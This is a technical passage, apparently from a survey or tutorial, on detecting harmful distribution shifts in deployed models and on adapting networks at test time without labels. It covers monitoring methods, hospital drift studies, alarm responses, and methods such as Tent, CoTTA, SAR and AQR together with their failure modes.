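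Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a small network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10%. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits' position consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. They also tested three levels of fog on CIFAR-10 photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A detector of visual change could easily have ranked the harm from these distortions in the wrong order.

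The method can react slowly because it averages over the whole period since release. If the network misreads 10% of its first 1,000 films and 30% of those that follow, the average does not exceed 17.5% until 600 more films have arrived, and the lower bound passes that level even later. Larger increases in error are quicker to detect. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that the expected delay of a related method shrinks as the increase grows. These methods also assume a fixed model, so a model that updates itself needs a different kind of monitoring.

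### Monitoring with few labels or none

Labels are often late or expensive. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a second model's estimates of the first model's error on each input. These estimates can be poor, so the method uses them only to separate inputs where the error is probably large from those where it is probably small. It raises an alarm when the share of inputs with probable large errors rises enough.

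The false-alarm guarantee now assumes that inputs the second model wrongly marks as large errors do not become more common after release. A new scanner could break this assumption by making films look difficult even though the network still reads them correctly. Detecting a changed diagnostic criterion still requires new labels.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data. They trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other states and to later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts. The low rate of false alarms is useful, but if a hospital's monitor missed half of the harmful shifts, the hospital could not assume its model was safe because no alarm had been raised.

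A few true labels can remove the need for this assumption. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label most inputs, then correct its bias with the few true labels. Suppose that, judged by the second model's labels, the X-ray network misreads 14% of 1,500 unlabelled films. On 100 films with true labels, the network misreads 18%, but the second model's labels give a figure of 13%. The method adds this 5-point difference to the 14%, which gives an estimated error rate of 19%. The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is bad, though a better one makes it more precise.

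The gain in speed was modest. In one experiment, noise gradually degraded CIFAR-10 images, and the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. For a language model answering questions, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only method at about step 530. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a hospital that wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer for an alarm when the error rate did cross the limit.

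Prinster and colleagues propose a monitor designed to ignore shifts that a simple correction can handle. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A shift toward young adults, who are common in the training data and easy to predict, needs no alarm. A shift toward a much older population might need one, as might a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children.

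WATCH runs two gamblers. The first looks only at inputs, without labels. When its profit shows that the inputs have changed, the system estimates the covariate-shift weights q(x)/p(x) described earlier and applies them to the calibration examples. The second gambler bets on p-values from these weighted examples and does need labels, because its scores measure how far each prediction was from the correct answer. The two results together suggest a cause:

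| Inputs changed? | Weighted monitor raises an alarm? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mild covariate shift |
| Yes | Yes | Covariate shift too severe to correct |
| No | Yes | Concept shift |

The diagnosis can be wrong when two changes coincide. If a new scanner and a new diagnostic criterion arrive in the same month, both gamblers profit and the table lists the scanner as the cause. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are accurate.

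In a test on US medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of people without making the model's predictions less reliable. An unweighted monitor raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. For concept shifts, the weighted monitor took an average of 116, 190 and 173 inputs to raise an alarm on three datasets, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for risk tracking with the same 1% limit on false alarms. The unweighted monitor was about as fast as the weighted one, so weighting reduces unnecessary alarms without speeding up the necessary ones. Risk tracking is slower partly because it requires evidence that errors have become more common, while the other two monitors can respond to any change in the scores.

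### Drift detection on hospital records

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural test of drift detection. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the disease reached a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A network checked the X-rays for 14 findings. The researchers compared groups of X-rays with an MMD test on the network's outputs and a compressed version of each image, neither of which requires a diagnosis.

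The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The network's average AUROC barely changed, but the shift may still have been harmful, because the AUROC covers only the 14 findings and would not reveal a failure to recognise a new disease. Kore and colleagues therefore suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels and test the network again.

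The test needed a lot of data. In simulated shifts with 4,000 films in each group, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. With 500 films, the test did not detect even large increases in the share of men. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 films. The researchers did not correct for repeated testing, so some alarms could be due to chance.

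Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, ran a similar test on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death within two weeks. They found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier data, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first lockdown. Some of the other shifts came from routine changes. At one hospital, the number of orders for two blood tests changed, and the model became worse for some groups of patients. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. Replacing a third blood test with a more sensitive version at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift.

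The study also reports that updating the model after each alarm raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. That figure is hard to believe, because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance. Both hospital studies replayed old records, so neither measured whether staff would have acted on an alarm or whether patients would have benefited.

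### Responding to an alarm

A radiologist can read a single flagged film, but an alarm about a month of films may leave no particular film to examine. The hospital then has to decide whether to retest the network, retrain it or take it offline. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) recommend planning the response before release, including the immediate action, how to assess the alarm's impact and how to fix the cause.

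| Response | X-ray network | Delivery drone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Give no diagnosis | Ignore the camera and rely on other sensors | Normal inputs also go without an answer |
| Ask a person | A radiologist reads the film | A remote operator takes over | Staff time and delay |
| Use a simpler safe controller | Apply a fixed rule that orders a second test | Slow down and land | Worse performance |
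| Stop | Take the network offline | Ground the fleet | Loss of a service that may still work for most inputs |

In the base-rate example with 1% outliers, a radiologist who spent five minutes on each of the 535 flagged films would need about 45 hours to find 40 outliers, reviewing more than 13 films for each one. With 10% outliers, the radiologist would review about two films per outlier. Raising the threshold reduces review time but lets more outliers through.

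The time available also limits the choice of response. A hospital can often wait an hour for a radiologist, but a drone that has failed to detect a pedestrian cannot wait for an operator. Sinha and colleagues therefore want monitors to use information from the whole robot to predict a failure before it happens. The fallback must also work in the conditions that caused the alarm. For example, if those conditions make the drone's camera images unreliable, landing is no safer than flying when the drone uses the same camera to choose its landing site.

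An alarm also needs a named person to respond to it and an agreed action for them to take. Without these, even an accurate alarm leaves the network running as before. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* describes a lack of clear responsibility for this work in hospitals. Health-care guidance cited in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, calls for tying each monitor to a stated clinical response.

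## Adapting to new conditions without labels

Retraining the X-ray network after an alarm can take weeks because radiologists must first label the new films. Test-time adaptation (TTA) needs no labels, so it can begin with the next batch of films.

### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Unlabeled films from a new scanner show how p(x), the distribution of inputs, has changed, but they contain no direct information about p(y | x), the correct diagnosis for a given film. Test-time adaptation (TTA) therefore cannot learn a revised diagnostic criterion from them.

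Unlabelled films help only if developers assume some link between films and diagnoses. Most methods assume that films with the same diagnosis form clusters, with few films in between. The network can then move its class boundaries into the gaps without using any diagnoses. Because the films don't show which diagnosis each cluster represents, this works only if the source model already classifies most of them correctly. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, warn that the same procedure would probably give poor results if it started from random parameters.

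### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep each feature on a standard scale. Such a layer subtracts the feature's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch of images. After deployment, it normally uses fixed values from the training data. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, but a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in foggy images. With the training statistics, a value of 2.5 becomes (2.5 − 0) / 1 = 2.5, which is extreme for the layers that follow. With statistics from the foggy images, it becomes (2.5 − 2) / 0.5 = 1, an ordinary value.

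A small batch gives unreliable statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blend the old and new values. With n new images, they treat the training statistics as if they came from N further images:

μ = (N μ_old + n μ_new) / (N + n)

σ² = (N σ²_old + n σ²_new) / (N + n)

With N = 16 and n = 48, the fog example has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.44, so the value 2.5 becomes about 1.5 after normalization. More foggy images would bring the normalized value closer to 1.

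The method assumes that the new conditions shift and stretch the features of all images in a similar way. This holds fairly well for ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five severity levels. Schneider and colleagues reduced the error rate of a ResNet-50 from 60.8% to 49.3% by recomputing its statistics separately for each corruption and severity. With blending, batches of only eight images gave 51.4%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports 51.3% with about 32 images.

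Adaptation also helped a ResNet-50 that had already been trained for robustness with AugMix, the augmentation method described earlier. It lowered the network's error rate from 51.7% to 40.2%, about the same improvement as for the ordinary network.

When Schneider and colleagues mixed different corruptions in each batch, renormalisation barely changed the error rate, which went from 61.1% to 60.9%. The error rate also stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary ResNet-50 networks get wrong. They conclude that corrupted images retain the useful features, which only need rescaling, while on ImageNet-A the network relies on the wrong features. The gain also disappeared for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and the largest of these became slightly worse. Very broad training may already provide the benefit of renormalisation.

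### Making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step to renormalisation. Their method, also called Tent, minimises the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are:

H(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Suppose the X-ray network gives one film probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for its three diagnoses, and another film 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. The first prediction has an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for an even split. The second has an entropy of 0.39.

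After a normalisation layer has computed x̄, it multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds an offset β, both learned in training:

x′ = γ x̄ + β

Tent changes only these scales and offsets, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. For each batch B, it does the following:

1. Recompute μ and σ in every normalisation layer.
2. Predict a class for each image.
3. Compute the loss L = (1/|B|) Σ H(x), the average entropy over the batch.
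4. Move every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers L.
5. Use the new values for the next batch.

For a single film, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to give all the probability to the diagnosis that is already most probable, even if it is wrong. Using one set of scales and offsets for a whole batch makes this harder, because each adjustment has to make many predictions more confident at once. However, the loss would also reach its minimum if the network gave every film the same label with full confidence, a failure called collapse.

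In the original tests, Tent had an error rate of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for renormalisation alone and 50.2% for a leading method of robust training. The researchers also tested Tent at the highest severity of corruption on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, corrupted versions of the small CIFAR photographs. In these tests, the network could go through all the test images before giving its final answers. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with renormalisation and 14.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, the rates were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%.

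Tent needs a network that is already reasonably accurate on the new data. A network trained on photographed house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits, and Tent reduced this to 10.0% after one pass through the data. In the reverse case, a network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%. Most of that network's predictions were already wrong, so making them more confident could easily reinforce the mistakes. Tent also did not improve accuracy on new photographs collected in the same way as the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, although networks make more errors on these than on the originals.

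Entropy is only a rough substitute for labels. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that changes in entropy and changes in the true classification loss had a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. Tent seems to work partly because it updates only scales and offsets. Updating all the parameters never improved on the source model.

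### Learning from a second task

A network can also train on a task whose labels developers can generate themselves. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to identify the angle. The angle serves as the label, so this task doesn't require anyone to label what the image shows.

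The network has shared early layers that split into two branches, one for the main task and one for rotation. Before release, developers train everything on the sum of two losses:

l_main(x, y) + l_rotation(x)

When a new image arrives, the system makes several randomly cropped and flipped copies of it and adjusts the shared layers in ten small steps to lower l_rotation. It then classifies the image through the main branch. Unlike Tent, this method needs special training, so a hospital could not apply it to a network it had bought ready-made.

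The method assumes that a change that helps with rotation also helps with the main task. Let g_main and g_rotation be the gradients of the two losses, which give the direction in which each loss rises fastest. After a small step of size η that lowers the rotation loss, the main loss changes by about

−η (g_main · g_rotation)

If the gradient of the main loss is (2, 1) and the gradient of the rotation loss is (1, 1), their dot product is 3, and a step of size 0.01 on the rotation loss lowers the main loss by about 0.03. If the rotation gradient is (−1, 1) instead, the dot product is −1 and the same step raises the main loss by about 0.01. Sun, Wang and colleagues proved that a positive product guarantees an improvement for a simple class of models when the steps are small enough. For real networks, they measured the average product on each of 75 corrupted test sets and found a correlation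 of 0.93 with the improvement in error rate. But a hospital could not check whether the product is positive for a new film, because computing the main gradient requires the correct diagnosis.

The choice of second task therefore matters. On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% with a fixed network to 21.6%, but left accuracy on aeroplanes at 70.2%. Many of the aeroplane pictures had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane in an empty sky offers few clues about which way is up. Chest X-rays might pose a similar problem, because a network could identify their rotation from the position of the neck without learning anything about the lungs.

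Unlike Tent, test-time training helped on the new CIFAR-10 test images. The error rate was 17.4% for an ordinary network, 16.7% for one trained on both tasks and then kept fixed, and 15.9% with adaptation. About half of the small gain therefore came from training on the extra task rather than from adaptation.

### A slowly changing teacher

Tent learns from the network's latest predictions, so one bad update can affect all later ones. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed CoTTA for conditions that keep changing. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns quickly and a teacher that changes slowly. Both start as the source model. For each batch, CoTTA does the following:

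1. The teacher predicts the probability of each class. If the source model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 altered copies of it.
2. The student takes a learning step towards the teacher's predictions. The loss is −Σ_c p_teacher(c | x) log p_student(c | x).
3. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's: θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student.
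4. CoTTA picks about 1% of the student's weights at random and restores their original values.

The system outputs the teacher's prediction. If α is 0.99, a sudden change in the student at first changes the teacher by only 1% as much. The teacher would still drift toward the student's errors if they persisted, so the fourth step randomly resets some weights to their original values. If each weight has a 1% chance of being reset at each update, it has a 63% chance of being reset within 100 updates. CoTTA thus relies on the assumptions that an average over recent models and altered copies is more accurate than the latest single prediction, and that the source model remains worth returning to.

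Wang, Fink and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of 15 corruptions at the highest severity, with no signal when one corruption replaced another. The ImageNet-C error rates are higher than those above because the earlier figures average over all five severities.

| Error rate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 46.4% | 82.4% |
| Renormalisation | 20.4% | 35.4% | 72.1% |
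| Tent | 20.7% | 60.9% | 66.5% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 32.5% | 63.0% |

Most of CoTTA's advantage over Tent on CIFAR-10-C came from the slow teacher, which on its own reduced the error rate to 18.3%. Adding averaging over altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding weight restoration lowered it to 16.2%. CoTTA requires considerable computation, since it updates every parameter of the student and may have to run the teacher 32 times on an unclear image.

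### Leaving out unreliable inputs

Another way to limit bad updates is to learn from fewer inputs. According to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a 2024 survey, work on a method called EATA found that adapting on high-entropy inputs can make a network worse. EATA minimises entropy as Tent does, but only on inputs whose entropy is already below a threshold. It also skips redundant inputs, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023).

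SAR, a later method, uses the same kind of filter and adds a safeguard against sensitive parameter settings. Instead of minimising the entropy at the current parameters θ, it minimises the highest entropy within a small distance ρ of them:

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of H(x; θ + ε) ]

This favours parameters that can change a little without much effect on the predictions, so a misleading batch should do less damage.

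*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets SAR's threshold at 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.44 for three diagnoses. With that threshold, SAR would learn from the film with an entropy of 0.39 and skip the one with 1.03.

The filter relies on the assumption that confident predictions are usually correct. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between a batch's average entropy and its accuracy, which supports this assumption for CLIP. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found a weak correlation between changes in entropy and changes in loss, so entropy may be a better guide to which inputs to trust than to how the network should change. The filter cannot remove inputs that the network confidently misclassifies, such as a film of an unknown disease that it labels healthy.

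Other filters check for disagreement. In *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation*, Ambekar, Hasny and colleagues (2025) give a network several final layers of different sizes and skip the update when the layers' predictions have too little in common. RMT, described in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), builds on CoTTA and filters out unreliable inputs before they influence the teacher.

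### Changing only the input or the output

A hospital can also leave the network unchanged and adapt its input instead, an option that Niu and colleagues list. In the simplest case, software could match the brightness and contrast of new films to those of the training films. This assumes that the differences come from the scanner. If they partly reflect disease, the adjustment could remove useful information.

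Correcting the output suits label shift, where only the frequencies of the diagnoses change. If p(y) is the share of each diagnosis in training and q(y) its share now, the corrected probability is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y) / p(y)

Suppose 80% of the training films showed healthy patients, 10% pneumonia and 10% heart failure, but in January the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The network gives a film probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Multiplying each probability by the new share divided by the training share (0.75, 3 and 1) and rescaling to a total of 100% gives 43%, 49% and 8%, so pneumonia becomes the most likely diagnosis. The hospital has to estimate the new shares without labels, usually from how often the network predicts each diagnosis, but a new scanner can also change how often it does so.

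### Matching whole distributions

A feature's mean and standard deviation do not fully describe its distribution. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, AQR, that matches the whole distribution to the one from training. Before release, developers run 10,000 training images through the network and record the percentiles of every feature. During use, AQR computes the same percentiles for each new batch and maps each value to the training value at the same rank. Suppose a feature's 70th and 71st percentiles were 0.5 and 0.9 in training and are 2.2 and 2.4 in fog. AQR maps a foggy value of 2.3, halfway between 2.2 and 2.4, to 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9.

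If a feature follows a bell curve in both conditions, AQR gives the same answer as renormalisation. It can also correct changes in the shape of the feature's distribution, as long as the new conditions preserve the order of the values. AQR works with networks that have no batch normalisation, including vision transformers and networks with group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image and so has no stored values to replace.

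Mehrbod and colleagues compared recent and older methods on ImageNet-C at the middle severity, in batches of 128 images. The table shows accuracy.

| Network | No adaptation | Renormalisation | Tent | SAR | AQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 41.6% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 53.2% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 55.7% | n/a | 55.7% | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet only | 49.7% | n/a | 49.7% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
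| Vision transformer, pretrained on a larger set | 60.0% | n/a | 54.9% | 59.8% | 63.8% |

Tent did not improve on renormalisation here, although it had reduced the error rate by almost six percentage points in the original study. On two of the other networks it performed the same as the unadapted model, so its updates were probably too small to matter with these settings. On the last network it lowered accuracy by five points. Tent's results thus seem to depend heavily on the settings and the network, and a hospital has no labels for choosing good settings.

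AQR had the best average for all four networks, but not the best result for every corruption. On the ResNet-50 with group normalisation, it lowered accuracy under one kind of noise from 54.5% to 50.9%.

### The best method depends on the shift

Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of adapting CLIP, the model that classifies a picture by comparing it with text labels. They ran all the methods in one shared codebase and sorted them into three families:

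- Parameter-based methods learn from the new images by changing numbers inside the model or its text labels. TPT adjusts the wording of the labels, represented as vectors, while TPS adds a small correction to each class's text vector. Tent, SAR and DeYO adjust normalisation layers.
- State-based methods keep CLIP fixed but build up a memory of earlier images. DoTA tracks the distribution of image features in each class, and OnZeta estimates how common each class is.
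- Inference-based methods use only the current image. ZERO, for example, makes 63 altered copies and combines the most confident predictions.

The tests covered three kinds of change in the images. The natural shifts were new ImageNet photographs, difficult photographs, sketches and artistic pictures of known classes. The fine-grained tests used ten collections with more specialised labels, such as aircraft models, flower species and types of land in satellite images. The corrupted images came from ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP and some of the adaptation methods, including the best one for each kind of change.

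| Method | Family | Natural | Fine-grained | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPT | Parameter | 59.9% | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| TPS | Parameter | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| Tent | Parameter | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| SAR | Parameter | 57.5% | 63.9% | 31.6% |
| DeYO | Parameter | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
| DoTA | State | 62.5% | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| OnZeta | State | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
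| ZERO | Inference | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |

For natural shifts, small corrections to the text vectors worked best, closely followed by DoTA's memory. Huang and colleagues suggest that these shifts mainly change how familiar classes look, so adjusting the match between picture and text is enough. For fine-grained classes, the five best methods all used a memory. A single picture of an unfamiliar aircraft contains little information about how its class differs from others, but many pictures together can reveal the differences.

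Methods that adjusted normalisation layers did best on corrupted images, probably because noise and blur directly alter the statistics that those layers control. Parameter-based methods had the highest score for two kinds of change, but the best methods adjusted different parameters for each. TPS helped little with corrupted images, and DeYO helped little with natural shifts.

Huang and colleagues also tested streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together, which they call label shift. Most methods performed about the same as unchanged CLIP and did not exploit the pattern. Two methods designed for such streams, StatA and MOON, process each batch as a whole. When all the images of one class arrived before the next class began, StatA reached 53.5% and MOON reached 71.0%. A hospital's films could form a similar stream if a clinic for one disease always meets on the same day.

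Taking more learning steps per image improved accuracy less than keeping only the most confident altered copies. On the difficult natural photographs of ImageNet-A, increasing TPT from one step per image to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, but lengthened the run from 26 minutes to 6.7 hours. The same increase improved TPS by less than one point. With a single learning step, keeping only the most confident 10% of the altered copies, instead of all of them, raised TPS from 50.8% to 58.5%. Most state-based and inference-based methods took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 0.35 for TPT.

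The study used only one random seed, so the half-point difference between TPS and DoTA could be due to chance. The researchers repeated many of the tests with an older version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50. TPS again did best on natural shifts and OnZeta on fine-grained classes, but the pattern for corrupted images did not clearly hold. BATCLIP, which adjusts normalisation layers, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 25.5% to 30.9% with the newer CLIP but lowered it from 11.3% to 3.2% with the older one, where a memory-based method did best. The study gives no results for SAR or DeYO on the older version.

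### Resetting or continuing

A system can reset to the source model after each input or batch, which researchers call episodic adaptation, or keep its changes and build on them. This choice matters a great deal for methods that learn, but it does not arise for methods such as AQR that recompute everything from each batch.

A model that keeps adapting from one input to the next can accumulate evidence about new conditions. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested an episodic and a continual version of test-time training. The episodic version took ten learning steps on each image and then discarded the changes, while the continual version took one step per image and kept the change. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the continual version's accuracy was still rising towards the end of 50,000 images. On CIFAR-10-C, its error rate averaged 20.4%, compared with 22.6% for a method that trained on the labelled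 source images and all the unlabelled test images together. They suggest that the continual version did better because it could forget the old conditions, while the other method had to work in both old and new ones. They intended the continual version for conditions that stay the same or change smoothly.

Resetting the model helps when conditions change abruptly. In the CIFAR-10-C sequence that Wang, Fink and colleagues used, Tent had an error rate of 20.7% when it never reset and 18.6% when it returned to the source model at each new corruption. The version with resets had to be given the timing of each change. In practice, this information might come from a drift detector, with some delay, or from a technician who knows that the hospital has replaced its scanner.

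Adaptation methods can also be tested on conditions that recur. Wang, Fink and colleagues adapted a model that labels each part of a street scene as they cycled it through fog, night, rain and snow ten times. In fog, Tent's score for the overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 69.0% in the first round to 61.8% in the tenth, below the unadapted model's 69.1%. CoTTA stayed at about 71%, which suggests that its slowly updated teacher and restored weights make long operation safer.

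Some methods are safe only with resets. TPT normally resets after every image. When Huang and colleagues let it keep adapting on ImageNet-A without resets, accuracy fell from 50.6% over the first 500 images to 10.8% over the fourth 500, and ended near 3%. When they used the true labels to select only altered copies that the model had classified correctly, accuracy stayed around 60% or higher without resets. It remained fairly stable when they replaced 20% of these copies with misclassified ones, but collapsed when they replaced half. Adapting without resets therefore seems workable when the model has classified most of the selected copies correctly, which a hospital cannot easily verify without labels.

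A memory outside the model is a compromise, because it lets the system use earlier images without repeatedly changing its parameters. The order of the images can still affect the results somewhat. In tests by Huang and colleagues on food photographs, one state-based method reached 87.3% when easy images came first and 85.7% when hard ones did, while the other three methods changed by less than half a percentage point.

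If films from many scanners arrive in random order, resetting the network after each film is safer, because what it learns from one may not apply to the next. If a hospital uses one new scanner for months, it can gain more by keeping the changes, with a way to restore the source model. Short tests may not show whether keeping the changes is safe. When *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times, even CoTTA with a very slow teacher eventually performed worse than the alternative it was compared with.

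## How unlabelled adaptation goes wrong

Test-time adaptation updates a network using its own predictions. If too many of them are wrong, each update can make the next predictions worse. Most early tests used short, shuffled streams of images and set no time limit, so they did not reveal several of the failures described below.

### Confident errors and collapse

Tent can lower the entropy of a batch by making wrong predictions more confident. Suppose the X-ray network only has to distinguish healthy films from pneumonia films. For each film, let z be the healthy logit minus the pneumonia logit, so the network predicts "healthy" when z is positive. A batch contains three healthy films with z = 2 and two pneumonia films with z = −1, so all five predictions are correct. The table shows what happens if an update adds the same offset to every z.

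| Offset | Average entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 3 of 5 |

The entropy falls throughout this path. At first, the network's confidence rises more on the three healthy films than it falls on the two pneumonia films. Once z for the pneumonia films has crossed zero, confidence on those films also rises as the offset grows, so reducing the loss moves their predictions further from the right answer. When every z is large, the loss is almost flat and does not move the network back. Collapse is not inevitable, because Tent could also lower the entropy by multiplying every z by the same factor, which would not change any answer.

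*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) analysed a small mathematical model with one normalisation layer and one linear layer. Depending on the noise in the data, accuracy either rose and stayed high, or rose at first and then collapsed. The weights kept growing during adaptation, both in this model and in a real network, but they became very large only after accuracy had collapsed, so their size gives no early warning.

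Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, tracked a ResNet-50 as it minimised entropy on noisy photographs. Under severe noise, the network began assigning every image to the same class. Its gradients grew sharply and then shrank to almost nothing, which suggests that some misleading images with large gradients disrupt adaptation. SAR skips high-entropy images for this reason. The network's features also became strongly correlated as this happened. A new version of SAR penalises this correlation and any bias in the features towards one class. It improved accuracy by 21.9% over the original in a test where the mix of classes kept changing.

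### Batches that contain one class

Renormalisation can fail even though it involves no learning. In the earlier fog example, a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across foggy images. Suppose this feature helps to tell dogs from cats, with a mean of 2.4 for foggy dogs and 1.6 for foggy cats, and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class. In a batch with equal numbers of both, a typical dog becomes (2.4 − 2) / 0.5 = 0.8 and a typical cat becomes −0.8. In a batch of only dogs, the mean is 2.4, so a typical dog becomes 0. A typical cat also becomes 0 in a batch of only cats. The batch mean depends on the animal as well as the weather, so subtracting it removes the difference that the classifier needs.

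Such batches are common when inputs arrive in the order they were recorded. A car on a motorway, for example, meets mostly other cars. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) reordered CIFAR-10-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together. Renormalisation's error rate rose from 21.6% on shuffled images to 73.4% on ordered ones, Tent's from 18.8% to 76.4%, and CoTTA's from 17.8% to 75.5%. The source model's error rate was 42.3% in either order.

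The same study used three recordings in their natural order: driving video with artificial rain, movement data from body sensors, and data from people's own phones. The table shows error rates.

| Method | Driving video | Body sensors | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.3% | 62.6% | 50.2% |
| Renormalisation | 35.4% | 68.6% | 56.0% |
| Tent | 39.6% | 64.1% | 56.0% |
| CoTTA | 35.4% | 68.7% | 56.0% |
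| NOTE | 10.9% | 51.0% | 45.4% |

Renormalisation, Tent and CoTTA all did worse than the source model on every recording. NOTE, the remedy Gong and colleagues propose, corrects the training statistics only when an input's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain. It learns from a memory of 64 inputs, balanced by predicted class. On CIFAR-10-C, its error rate was 21.1% for ordered images and 20.1% for shuffled ones. Its gain on the driving video was smaller than the variation between runs. NOTE needs special normalisation layers during training, so a hospital could not add it to a network already trained without them.

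### Small batches

The mean of a small batch is unreliable even when the batch contains several classes. If each foggy image contributes one value with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of n images has a typical error of 0.5 / √n, which is 0.06 for 64 images and 0.16 for ten. Methods that learn from every batch also make more updates when the same images arrive in smaller batches.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* compared batch sizes on a long stream that repeated ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions 20 times. CoTTA's accuracy was 52.8% with batches of 64 images but 3.8% with batches of ten, far below the source model's 18.0%. The accuracy of renormalisation alone fell only from 31.4% to 26.9%, so unreliable batch statistics cannot by themselves explain most of CoTTA's loss.

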